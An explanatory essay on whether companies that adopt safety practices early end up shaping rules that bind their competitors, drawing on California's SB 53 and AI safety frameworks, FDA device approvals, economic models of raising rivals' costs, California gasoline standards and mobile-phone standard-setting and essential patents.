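# Whether early compliant AI firms end up writing the rules competitors must follow

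## How one company's safety practice becomes a rule for others

Governments that regulate a new technology often start from safety practices that some companies already follow. The law may then require competitors to adopt a practice that one company took up early. For example, on 8 September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill on the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The main requirement was to publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. Anthropic first published one in 2023. The State Assembly passed the bill four days after the endorsement, and it became law on 29 September, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence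 models* (2025).

Anthropic's reading of this sequence is that the law made a good practice the minimum standard, since developers might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure work in order to compete. Sceptics say that a company already bearing the cost of a rule gains when its competitors have to bear it too, and gains most when the rule costs them more (economists call this raising rivals' costs). Dickinson (2026) takes the sceptical side in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that dominant technology companies often promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to comply. Both readings can be true of the same law. The dispute is much older than AI and has come up in telecoms, medical devices and chemicals, where researchers have had time to measure some of the results.

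### Three channels

A company's practice can reach its competitors through a technical standard, through the route to official approval, or through a regulatory definition.

A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how a product or process must work, or of how to test it. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs standard-setting in Europe, defines a standard as a specification that a recognised body adopts for repeated use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". Companies may still have to follow a standard because large buyers insist on it, products do not work together without it, or a law refers to it. In Europe, for example, a company that follows certain standards gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities treat it as meeting the matching parts of the law.

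The wording of a standard can determine whether competitors' products meet it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a water pipe. A performance standard states how much pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test a sample. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter. A company that makes stainless steel pipe can pass the pressure test but cannot meet the copper requirement, however good the pipe. If a committee copies one company's design into a standard instead of specifying the result the design achieves, competitors have to build the product that company's way.

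A standards body makes the formal decision, but who votes varies from body to body. At 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, working groups made up largely of company representatives look for consensus. If they fail, the chair can call a vote, and under 3GPP's working procedures a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast. When the European Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard, a 2022 amendment allows only representatives of the national standards bodies to accept the request or adopt the finished text.

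Company material enters standards at the drafting stage. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national members vote on whether to start work and nominate experts, who then write the working draft as individuals, not as national delegates. At 3GPP, companies submit written contributions. Full members can propose changes to a specification, observers can send documents for information only, and guests can send none. In a column, PYMNTS (2024) reported that six companies (Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE) had made 54% of the written contributions since 2016, although they represent about 1% of the membership. That figure counts documents submitted, not how much of their content the groups accepted.

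The approval route works through conformity assessment, the procedure by which a company shows that it, or its product, meets a rule. Sometimes the company can declare this itself, sometimes an outside auditor has to check, and sometimes an official body has to approve the product before anyone can sell it. Official approval gives the first applicant an unusual role, most clearly in the De Novo procedure of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A maker uses it for a new kind of medical device when no equivalent is legally on the market. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the maker proposes a risk class for the device and supplies test data. If it proposes the middle class, it also proposes "special controls", which are safety requirements specific to that type of device. The FDA then decides on the request.

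If the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new legal category for the whole device type and publishes the special controls that go with it. The first device also becomes a "predicate" against which later makers can compare their own. The first company's data and proposals therefore reach the regulator before any rule for the device type exists. The new category can help competitors as well as bind them. Later makers can notify the FDA that their device is substantially equivalent to the first, and the agency's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) describes this route as less burdensome than the one the first maker had to take.

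A regulatory definition is the wording or numbers in a law that determine which companies, products or risks it covers. The legislature sets the definition, though it may let an agency adjust it later. SB 53, for example, places heavier duties on developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). It also defines "catastrophic risk", which determines the kinds of harm a developer's framework must address (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

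A company's document can enter the drafting process at any time before the wording is final, as testimony, a letter, draft language that a lobbyist gives to a legislator's staff, or a published example for the drafters to copy. For SB 53, the published examples probably mattered more than Anthropic's endorsement. Anthropic commented on the definitions in September 2025, calling the bill's computing threshold "an acceptable starting point" and welcoming the exemption for smaller companies, but by then the Assembly's vote was days away. Companies' safety frameworks had been public for much longer. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, and traces the frameworks' effect on binding rules in the EU, California and New York.

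### What "first" means

A company can be first by inventing a practice, complying before others do, or winning the first official approval, and different companies may do each. AI safety frameworks came partly from people outside the companies that adopted them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a general proposal for such frameworks, and the analyst Holden Karnofsky described their structure as "if-then commitments," under which a developer must have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X.

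Anthropic was arguably the first to comply with SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to detail how it would meet it. Anthropic described much of the plan as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The plan came too late to shape the law, which dates from September, but the policy Anthropic published in 2023 could have influenced it. The plan could still affect how competitors write their own or what a federal law looks like. When Anthropic released it, the company also asked for the same practices to be written into federal law.

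SB 53 requires developers to publish and report safety information but not to get approval, so no company was the first to be approved under it. In medical devices, by contrast, the first approval creates the category.

An "early compliant firm" is a company that adopts a safety practice, or passes a safety test, before the law requires it or before its rivals do. An inventor that never uses its invention does not qualify. Size alone does not qualify a company either, since a large manufacturer may let a start-up pay for the first approval and then follow by a shorter approval route.

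Such a company may still benefit from the rule, because a fixed compliance cost takes a smaller share of a larger business's revenue. A cost of $2 million a year is 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion and 10% for one with sales of $20 million. Dickinson notes that in 2019 California's attorney general expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the cost of the state's privacy rules. Because this advantage comes from size, a large company would have it whether it complied first or last. Evidence that large firms gain from a rule therefore does not by itself show that they gained from complying early.

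### Influence, entrenchment and capture

Arguments about these cases often confuse influence, entrenchment and regulatory capture. A company has influence when the text of a rule would have been different without it. Entrenchment occurs when a rule, whatever its purpose, gives existing companies a lasting advantage by making it harder for new ones to enter or grow. Regulatory capture is a more serious charge. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. An industry can benefit from a rule without having captured the regulator, because the benefit may be a coincidence, a mistake, or a by-product of a rule that serves the public well.

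A company can largely write a rule without gaining a lasting advantage from it. Suppose five companies make gas heaters. One of them, Alder, has for years fitted a valve that shuts off the gas when the flame goes out, and it runs each valve design through 1,000 test cycles. After a house fire, the safety agency asks all five companies how they test. Only Alder has a written procedure, and the agency adopts it almost word for word. The other companies can comply easily, because several suppliers sell a suitable valve for $4 and an independent laboratory can run the test in a day. A year later, all five companies sell heaters that pass. The public has safer heaters at slightly higher prices, and market shares have hardly moved.

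Small changes to the story would produce the other outcomes. If the agency had required Alder's patented valve, competitors would have needed Alder's permission to sell heaters. Entrenchment would then be likely, even if the valve were the safest available. If all five companies had together persuaded the agency to accept 100 cycles when its engineers had recommended 1,000, that would look like capture, though no company would have gained an advantage over the others.

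Real cases are harder to classify. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the US workplace limits on cotton dust once they complied. He presumed that the capital cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. The sceptical account of early compliance in AI is very similar. Carpenter and Moss object that inertia, broad public support or the general difficulty of changing American law could explain the rule's stability and the lack of opposition to it equally well. Viscusi may have been right, but the large firms' silence is weak evidence for his explanation.

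The evidence of industry influence is much stronger for California's 2018 consumer privacy law. By Dickinson's account, legislators rushed the law through to head off a stricter ballot initiative and relied in part on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. He treats the episode as an illustration of capture risk, but accepts that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights and that this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. It may fit what Carpenter and Moss call "weak capture", where industry influence makes a rule less beneficial but the public is still better off than with no rule. They reserve "strong capture" for rules so distorted that the public would be better off with none, or with a complete replacement. Weakly captured rules therefore need repair rather than removal.

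### Questions to ask of each case

Three questions help to tell these outcomes apart:

1. Did the early firm's practice come to bind other companies?
2. Was the rule stricter or weaker than it would otherwise have been?
3. Did rivals pay more, wait longer or leave the market?

Documents can largely establish whether a company's practice came to bind others. The practice must predate the rule, and the rule must resemble it in ways unlikely to be chance. Even then, both may come from a common source, and if a dozen companies publish similar frameworks, a law that resembles one will resemble the others too. Unlike a statute, a voluntary standard binds competitors only to the extent that they have no workable alternative.

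A company's effect on a rule's strictness is harder to judge, because nobody can observe the rule that the regulator would have written without the company's involvement. Engstrom (2013) argues that any claim of regulatory capture depends on a difficult counterfactual and some conception of the public interest. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese writes that lobbying can be observed but influence cannot. He imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to replace a rule costing tens of billions of dollars with one costing billions. The industry is better off than if it had not lobbied but worse off than with no rule, so whether it "benefited" depends on the baseline.

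The best available substitute for the rule that would have been written without the company is usually an earlier draft, a proposal by an agency's own staff, or a rule another country wrote for the same product without the company's involvement. In the California privacy case, the substitute is the ballot initiative, which is imperfect because voters never got to decide on it.

Measuring the effect on rivals also requires a comparison group of companies, products or places that resemble the affected ones but did not come under the rule, because companies leave markets and costs rise for many reasons. Suppose the number of heater makers falls from 40 to 30 in the three years after a new safety rule. If the number of companies making a similar appliance with no new rule falls from 40 to 32 over the same years, then eight of the ten heater makers would probably have left anyway, and the rule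 accounts for about two departures. This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, so it would be wrong if a recession hit heaters harder than the other appliance.

Without a similar market for comparison, it is too easy to find winners and losers and stop there. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote with approval, warned that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some. Counting only the companies that leave a market can also understate the harm, because some companies never enter as a result of the rule. Those companies leave no record, so their absence can be detected, if at all, only by comparing the number of new entrants with the number in a similar market without the rule.

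## When a company gains from stricter rules for everyone

Companies usually oppose rules that cost them money, so when one asks for a stricter rule, economists look for a gain that outweighs the cost. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of such gains in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state has a power to compel that no company has, and an industry can use it to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

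Stigler thought that control over entry was often worth more to an industry than cash. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and refiners would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. But cash would have drawn new refiners into the business, and the existing ones would have had to share it.

Stigler's claim is too sweeping. A ProMarket essay published fifty years after his article listed overclaiming first among its weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Drug testing requirements, for example, impose costs that established companies can bear far more easily than small innovators.

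Stigler was also writing about whole industries, not about one company and its rivals. Within an industry, he expected politics to help small firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8%. His theory therefore doesn't explain how a company could gain an advantage over its rivals by complying early.

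### The price has to rise by more than the cost

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can gain when costs rise for both it and its rivals. It considers a market with one large firm and many rivals, each too small to affect the price. A small rival keeps producing until one more unit would cost it as much as the market price. If a rule makes each unit more expensive to produce, the small firms cut their output, some may close, and the price rises. The large firm's costs rise too, so it gains only if the higher price more than makes up for the increase.

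The large firm's profit is the price minus its average cost, multiplied by its output. If it goes on producing exactly as much as before, then:

change in profit = (Δp − ΔAC) × x

Here x is the firm's output before the rule, Δp is the rise in the price at which it can still sell x, and ΔAC is the rise in its average cost of producing x. The firm gains if Δp is larger than ΔAC. It may gain even if Δp falls slightly short, because it can adjust its output.

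In a hypothetical case, a firm sells 10 million units a year at $50, with an average cost of $40, and makes a profit of $100 million. A new rule adds $2 to its unit cost and $6 to its rivals'. If the price rises to $53, the firm makes $11 a unit, or $110 million. If customers readily switch to something else, the price may rise only to $51, and the firm makes $90 million, less than it would have made without the rule.

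A company that already follows the practice gains from almost any rise in price, because the rule adds little or nothing to its costs. This is true only if the company would have kept up the practice anyway. If competition would soon have forced it to stop, the rule takes away a future saving and so costs the company more than its accounts show.

Higher costs do not always reduce rivals' profits. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1987), Salop and Scheffman found cases in which small rivals' profits also rise, because the price goes up by more than their average cost. In other cases, the price falls. Evidence that a rule raised rivals' costs therefore does not by itself show that it hurt them. Salop and Scheffman's 1983 measure of welfare counts only the gains of consumers and producers, so it leaves out the harm to third parties that many safety rules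 exist to prevent.

In the main model, the large firm can choose how strict the rule will be, but real companies have to get a government to agree.

### Complying early to bring about a stricter rule

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, shows how a company might persuade a government that cares only about the public interest to tighten its rules. Two firms compete over two periods. Each can use a dirty, cheap technology or a clean, more expensive one, and one firm can use the clean one at lower cost than the other. Both firms know whether clean production is fairly cheap or very expensive, but the government does not. The government wants to require the clean technology only if it is fairly cheap, and initially suspects that it is very expensive.

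The more efficient firm would gain from the requirement whether compliance costs are high or low, so the government has no reason to believe the firm's assurances that they are low. Early compliance is better evidence, because a firm that adopts the clean technology before it has to gives up some profit, and gives up more if clean production is expensive. The later advantage is worth that sacrifice only if costs are low. When the government sees the firm comply early, it correctly concludes that costs are low and makes the clean technology compulsory. The firm then recovers its lost profit at its rival's expense.

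This works only under conditions that Denicolò calls restrictive. The efficient firm must gain from the rule even though its own costs rise. In one worked version, its cost advantage over its rival has to be larger than its own extra cost of complying. The rule must be one that is worth having only if compliance is cheap, and the government must be sceptical enough that it would not impose the rule without the signal. The firm must also value profits after the rule enough to justify the early sacrifice.

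If those later profits matter a great deal, a firm with high costs will sometimes comply early too. The signal then becomes unreliable, and the government may impose a rule that does more harm than good. In Denicolò's numerical example, this can happen only if the period after the rule counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the period before it. That seems plausible for a rule that may last for decades.

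Denicolò also models a market with one established firm and a newcomer that must pay a fixed cost to enter. Neither firm is better at clean production, but the newcomer can recover its entry cost only if there is no rule. By complying early, the established firm can bring about a rule that keeps the newcomer out, accepting higher costs to remain a monopoly. When compliance costs are low, the rule still leaves society better off because the harm it prevents outweighs the loss of competition.

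Denicolò's main real example is gasoline. In 1992 California's Air Resources Board introduced tighter rules for cleaner-burning gasoline. The refiners' association strongly opposed them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the board to consider it as the basis for the new standard. A 2005 case study by J. Brown, which Denicolò cites, found that the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened. This fits the signalling account well, though concentration can also rise for other reasons.

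Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, reaches a related result without hidden information. A regulator announces a standard, firms do research to make it cheaper to meet, the regulator revises the standard based on the results, and the firms then compete. The cheaper compliance becomes, the tighter the regulator will make the rule, so in Puller's example a monopolist does no research. If the firm has a competitor, however, a tighter rule also raises the competitor's costs, which gives the firm a reason to get ahead in research.

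Puller calculates that with a monopolist, a regulator that cannot commit to its first standard achieves 83% of the possible improvement in welfare, compared with 98% for one that can. With two competing firms, the figures are 99% and 100%. The gap is smaller because a firm that holds back on innovation risks its competitor innovating and bringing about a rule that hurts it.

The wish to hurt a rival can therefore benefit the public, at least in this model. Puller assumes one standard for all firms, a regulator that cannot commit to a standard in advance, and research that rivals cannot easily copy. When 80% of each firm's technology spills over to the other, neither does any research. He also warns that the results are sensitive to the equations he chose.

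The outcome also depends on how much harder compliance is for one firm than for the other. If the gap is modest, the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the weaker firm competitive. If it is larger, the stronger firm innovates heavily, the regulator sets a very strict standard, and the weaker firm leaves the market. If it is larger still, the regulator gives up on the rule. A leader that wants a strict rule therefore needs to be ahead, but not so far ahead that the regulator decides nobody else could comply and drops the rule.

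Puller's example of how this can go wrong also comes from California's gasoline rules. The oil company Unocal applied for a patent on cleaner gasoline in December 1990. Six months later it presented research to the board showing that refiners could cut emissions fairly cheaply. In November 1991 the board adopted standards that overlapped with critical parts of the patent application, which Unocal had not mentioned. The company announced its patent and its plan to collect royalties in January 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect. Courts later ruled that it could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. Cheaper compliance was a good reason to tighten the standard, but Unocal's competitive advantage came from owning the method the standard called for.

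### Complying early to avoid a stricter rule

Firms can also comply early to prevent stricter rules. *Self-regulation and social welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that avoid a stricter law by voluntarily cutting pollution enough to weaken the case for one. According to Puller's summary, data on releases of toxic chemicals are consistent with this behaviour.

A company that adopts a safety practice early may therefore be hoping for a stricter rule or a weaker one, and the practice may look the same either way. Knowing that a stricter law followed doesn't help much to tell which. As Denicolò points out, an attempt to prevent a law may fail, or it may only make the law milder than it would have been. Firms may also just see a law coming and prepare for it. Denicolò cites research on US appliance and clean air laws in which firms clearly moved before the rules tightened,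 but the researchers could not tell whether the firms wanted to influence the rules or only anticipated them.

The company's requests are better evidence of its motive. A company trying to prevent regulation would most like no new law at all, while one that expects to gain from regulation may lobby for it, as Arco did. Who complies also matters. Firms trying to prevent a law have a common interest and often act together, for example through a trade association. A firm seeking an advantage over the others will tend to break with them, and it should be able to comply more cheaply than they can.

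A company can also want something between a strict rule and no rule, like the industry in Coglianese's example that ends up with a new but much cheaper rule. It could then lobby sincerely for regulation while weakening it. Private lobbying records are more useful here than public endorsements, because a company can publicly endorse a bill while privately asking for changes to it.

Some early compliance may have little to do with regulators, because customers may prefer to buy from a company that behaves well. Denicolò thinks this explains changes to consumer products better than changes to production processes or to goods sold to other businesses, which the public rarely sees.

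### Favouring early firms without capture

A company can gain from a rule, or from the way officials apply it, without having influenced either. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, asked whether a regulator with no bias toward any producer would still favour established firms. In his model of drug approval, the regulator watches test results come in and must decide when to approve a new drug. If it approves a dangerous drug, its reputation suffers, and a later recall does not repair the damage. If it waits, it learns more, but patients who need the drug press for a decision. Its best policy is to approve once the estimated danger falls below a threshold, which rises as the regulator becomes more certain of its estimate.

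Two advantages follow even though every firm has the same political influence. The regulator knows more about a company that has submitted many products, so it starts each review with less uncertainty and can finish sooner. This can hold even if the company's safety record is somewhat worse than average. The first drug for a disease also gets a quicker decision, because its potential patients have no alternative and press hardest for it. Once some of them have a treatment, the pressure drops and the next drug waits longer, sometimes even if it is somewhat better.

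Researchers have found that larger and more experienced companies get faster drug approvals. Carpenter argues that this pattern, which many would treat as a sign of capture, would appear even without it. He suggests ways to tell the explanations apart. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of large firms should shrink or disappear when researchers compare firms with similar numbers of past applications. The advantage of being first should depend on how well patients, rather than producers, have organised. Both explanations may be true, since a company with political influence would gain even more from being first.

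Carpenter's model assumes that products arrive at a fixed rate, whatever the regulator does. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) instead lets firms decide what to submit, and large firms no longer always have the advantage. When testing is short, the regulator approves more bad products from large firms than from small ones, and when testing is long, the reverse is true. The paper finds support for this reversal in FDA drug approvals. Both models cover approvals, not technical standards or legal definitions. A similar effect on those is plausible, because officials who have spent years reading one company's safety reports may trust its methods more easily than a newcomer's, but neither model shows it.

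### Moral and commercial supporters

Legislators, unlike Carpenter's regulator, usually need supporters before they can pass a rule. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a common alliance behind regulation, which he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could defend in public, and the bootleggers had a financial interest in keeping the law in place. Support from both groups made the law easier to pass and more likely to last.

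Finding the bootlegger behind a rule is not a reason to dismiss the rule, though people often use this account that way. The bootleggers' profits are no evidence about whether Sunday closing reduced the harm from drinking. Similarly, the chemical company DuPont stood to gain from selling substitutes for CFCs, but this had no bearing on whether CFCs damaged the ozone layer. A sincere moral supporter doesn't make a rule good either, since sincere people can support rules that do not work.

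Commercial support gives legislators a reason to read a rule closely, because a company's advantage often lies in the details. They can ask whether the rule would protect people just as well without the feature that burdens rivals. In the Unocal case, California could have required companies to disclose pending patents before it adopted its gasoline standard, and the gasoline would probably have been just as clean. Sometimes the burden and the protection are inseparable, as when a rule bans a dangerous chemical that only one company has learned to replace. Then the government has to decide whether the protection is worth the loss of competition.

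### Who bears a fixed cost

Rules often exempt small companies to limit that loss. An invented example shows how far an exemption helps. A safety rule costs each company it covers $30 million a year for testing staff, audits and documentation, regardless of size. Before the rule, three companies each make a profit of 10% of revenue.

| Annual revenue | Profit before the rule | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Profit, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, companies below $500 million exempt | Profit, companies below $500 million exempt |
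|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 0.3% | $970 million | 0.3% | $970 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | 6% | $20 million | 6% | $20 million |
| $200 million | $20 million | 15% | loss of $10 million | 0% | $20 million |

Without an exemption, the smallest company loses money and will probably leave the market unless investors cover its losses. The cost is small for the largest company, and if it complied early, it was already spending the $30 million. A fixed cost does not make an extra unit more expensive to produce, so it raises prices mainly by driving companies out or discouraging new ones from entering. With unchanged sales, the largest company would need a price increase of only 0.3% to cover the whole cost.

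The exemption removes the burden from the smallest company, but the other two pay the same amount as before. The company with revenue of exactly $500 million is now the hardest hit of the three, and it competes with exempt companies almost as large. A company with revenue of $499 million makes $49.9 million in profit. If its revenue grows by $1 million, its profit falls to $20 million, and it would need about $800 million in revenue to earn $49.9 million again.

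The jump in compliance costs would be smaller if the duties grew gradually with revenue, or if small companies were cheaper to audit. In this example, a company just below the revenue threshold has a reason to stop growing or to sell itself to a larger one. The largest company could buy it without raising its own compliance costs, as long as the $30 million also covers the combined business.

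## Mobile phone standards: committee work and essential patents

Unocal could collect royalties because California's gasoline rules called for a method it had patented. Mobile phone standards routinely call for patented methods too. No law requires phone makers to follow these standards, but a phone that departs from them will not connect to the network. Following them means using thousands of inventions on which companies claim patents, and many of those companies helped write the standards.

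Mobile technology comes in generations. 2G, mainly the European GSM standard, brought digital calls and text messages in the early 1990s. 3G, mainly the W-CDMA standard, brought faster data about a decade later, and 4G and 5G followed around 2010 and 2019. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed GSM and in 1998 joined with standards bodies from Japan and elsewhere to set up 3GPP.

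### How a proposal becomes part of the standard

According to Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011), in *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims*, at least four firms must support a "work item" before 3GPP starts work on a new feature, and 3GPP then expects those firms to contribute until the drafting is complete. More than 300 firms were members in 2000, but only 58 supported a work item. Ericsson supported the most, with 34.

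For a large feature, 3GPP often runs a study first. Companies compare candidate solutions against agreed requirements, usually with simulations, and the group records its conclusions in a technical report. A company that already has a prototype has an advantage because it can bring measurements to the first meeting and suggest test conditions it knows its design can handle.

The volume of written contributions also favours large companies. IPWatchdog (2021) counted more than 100,000 in 2021, before the year was over, or about 400 per working day. A company with dozens of delegates can divide them up, but a small company can follow only a few topics.

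A delegate called the rapporteur edits the draft and reports on progress. The rapporteur usually comes from one of the companies behind the proposal. Rapporteurs record what the group has agreed and have no right to decide anything themselves, but they often write the first complete text, and others then have to argue for changes to it.

The working groups seek consensus, which means only that nobody sustains an objection. Bekkers and colleagues describe small groups whose members know each other well and often consider each other friends. They suggest that delegates in such a group may accept a colleague's patented technology as long as the colleague accepts theirs. This benefits everyone present, but the companies that will later have to pay for the patents may not be represented.

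Once 3GPP has approved a specification, companies can alter it only through change requests, which set out the exact edit and the reason for it. 3GPP collects the finished work into a release and "freezes" it, after which it accepts corrections but no new functions. ETSI and the other partner bodies then publish the text as their own standards. Being ready early helps at this stage too, because a complete proposal can be chosen over a better one that will miss the freeze, and a company whose design already matches the text can start production while others redesign.

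Some of the influence comes from work outside 3GPP. Leiponen, in *Competing through cooperation*, used panel data and found that firms in outside technical consortia contributed significantly more to new specifications in 3GPP's committees. Once a firm had become central in the committees, it could influence the specifications further through change requests. Because panel data follow the same firms over several years, they help separate the effect of consortia from lasting differences between firms, such as size. They are less able to rule out that firms join consortia because they already have a technology to promote.

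The choice of radio technology for 3G suggests how much a head start can help. In 1997 Japan, whose earlier mobile standards had never succeeded abroad, adopted a 3G standard before anyone else. Its largest operator, NTT DoCoMo, ordered a trial network from Japanese companies and from Ericsson, Nokia, Motorola and Lucent. This pushed Europe to hurry. ETSI's members sorted their proposals into five groups, two of them serious contenders. Nokia and Ericsson supported one that was largely identical to the Japanese choice. Alcatel and Siemens, which had no part in the Japanese trials at that point, supported the other.

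ETSI chose the Nokia and Ericsson proposal in early 1998, in what Bekkers and colleagues call the most difficult and controversial decision in its history. By then the proposal's supporters had a customer and the prospect of a standard that would work on two continents. The technology may also have been better. It came out of a European research programme, and Japan had picked it over the alternatives before ETSI voted.

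### Essential patents and the GSM licences

A patent is "essential" if nobody can make equipment that meets the standard without using the invention. ETSI's definition is based on technical grounds, not commercial ones, so a patent is not essential if another method would also comply, even at twice the cost. Companies declare their own patents essential, and ETSI does not check whether they are right.

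GSM was the first standard where essential patents caused a serious dispute. Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2000), in *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure*, examined the case with a database of GSM's essential patents, which they compiled from international patent statistics and manufacturers' declarations to ETSI. GSM's designers had tried to prevent any one patent owner from blocking the standard, but the final version still contained many essential patents.

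Motorola held more essential GSM patents than any other company, and it did not license them to everyone on equal terms. It preferred cross-licences, in which two companies let each other use their patents, and signed these with only a few large suppliers: Siemens, Alcatel, Nokia and Ericsson. Tech Insider's *Motorola and Nokia Sign GSM Licensing and Certification Agreement* reproduces the 1993 announcement of one of these deals, in which Nokia predicted that the agreement would make GSM more attractive to operators and so expand the whole market. By 1996 the five companies had roughly 85% of the market for GSM networks and phones.

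A company without patents to trade had little to offer Motorola, so the licences probably kept some competitors out. Japanese manufacturers, for example, supplied very little GSM equipment, although they were strong in electronics. But the licences cannot explain the whole 85%. Ericsson, Siemens and Alcatel were already among Europe's main telephone suppliers and had long relationships with the operators, while Japanese companies had a different standard to serve at home. Nobody knows how much the five would have sold if every company could have bought a licence.

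### The FRAND promise and what it costs to enter

ETSI responded in the early 1990s with a policy that most standards bodies have since copied. Members must make a reasonable effort to tell ETSI about patents that could become essential. ETSI then asks each owner to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If an owner refuses, ETSI tries to write the standard to avoid the patent, and drops the work if that fails. Anyone who wants to use the standard can rely on the promise, whether or not they are a member. The policy cannot force patent owners outside the organisation to promise anything.

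A FRAND commitment does not set a price. A fee that is reasonable given what the invention adds to a phone can be very different from one that is reasonable given how many other patent owners the phone maker also has to pay. The difference matters because the phone maker's total royalties grow with each patent owner it pays.

A hypothetical phone sells for $400. Four companies, A to D, own large patent portfolios and charge the rates below, and many smaller owners together charge another 3.5%. All four companies make phones and have agreed to let each other use their patents for free. A newcomer owns no essential patents.

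| Patent owner | Rate | Newcomer pays per phone | Company A pays per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $8 | $0 |
| B | 1.5% | $6 | $0 |
| C | 1% | $4 | $0 |
| D | 1% | $4 | $0 |
| All others | 3.5% | $14 | $14 |
| Total | 9% | $36 | $14 |

If each phone costs either company $350 to make and sell, the newcomer keeps $14 and company A keeps $36. Company A also receives $8 for every phone the newcomer sells. Every patent owner may have kept its promise, since it offers the newcomer the same rate as any other company without patents. Company A gave up the royalties it could have charged B, C and D, but in exchange it has a much lower cash cost on each phone and can cut its price further in a price war.

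Companies often pay less than the sum of the announced rates, because they negotiate and offset some fees by cross-licensing patents. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* cites a LexisNexis estimate that 5G licensing is worth about $15 billion a year. Spread over a billion devices, that would be $15 each.

### Technical merit or a seat on the committee

If committees choose the best technology, its owners arguably deserve the royalties. Several studies have tried to separate a technology's merit from its owner's influence on the committee, mostly by counting how often later patents cite the patents involved. An invention that many others build on tends to be cited often, but citations are a rough measure of merit.

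The 2011 study by Bekkers and colleagues compared 752 US patents that companies had declared essential to W-CDMA with about 9,600 randomly chosen patents from the same period and technical fields. It measured merit by dividing each patent's citations by the average for patents from the same year. It measured involvement by the number of work items the owner supported and, separately, by the owner's voting weight in ETSI, which runs from 1 to 45 and depends on the company's telecoms revenue.

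Merit and involvement both mattered, and involvement mattered more. In the simplest analysis, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in citations raised the odds that a patent was on the essential list by about 32%. The same increase in work items multiplied the odds by about 2.5, and the figure for voting weight was almost identical. Controlling for the owner's size, research spending and other characteristics narrowed the gap, but involvement still had nearly twice the effect of merit on the scale used in the study.

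These figures probably overstate the difference. Citations are a noisy measure of merit, which makes its effect look smaller than it is. Companies that support many work items may do so because they are good at the technology. Voting weight is less open to this objection, which is why it was of particular interest in the study, but companies with large telecoms revenues may also do the most relevant research. The study also covers only patents that companies claim are essential, and active members may be more diligent about making claims. Merit clearly counted for something, since the most cited patent in the sample, with 617 citations, was a Qualcomm patent that was probably the key to the radio technology behind W-CDMA.

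The timing of patent applications gives a closer view of how companies benefit from taking part in standards work. In *Just-in-time inventions and the development of standards*, Kang and Bekkers (2013) studied the first 77 meetings that developed W-CDMA and its 4G successor, LTE, over more than 12 years. They matched 939 participants to patent applications and also collected outsiders' patents, for a total of more than 14,000 patents. Companies applied for far more of the patents they later declared essential just before or during meetings than at other times.

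This timing alone might be innocent, because in Europe an inventor who reveals an idea before applying for a patent usually loses the right to one, so a careful company will apply shortly before it presents a proposal. But the patents filed around the time of the meetings had considerably lower technical merit than the others. Kang and Bekkers conclude that these patents benefit only their owners and impose unnecessary costs on the public. The practice was most common among companies that both develop the technology and sell the products, and among the leaders of the previous standard. This is probably the best evidence in telecoms that an early lead in one generation helps a company get its patents into the next.

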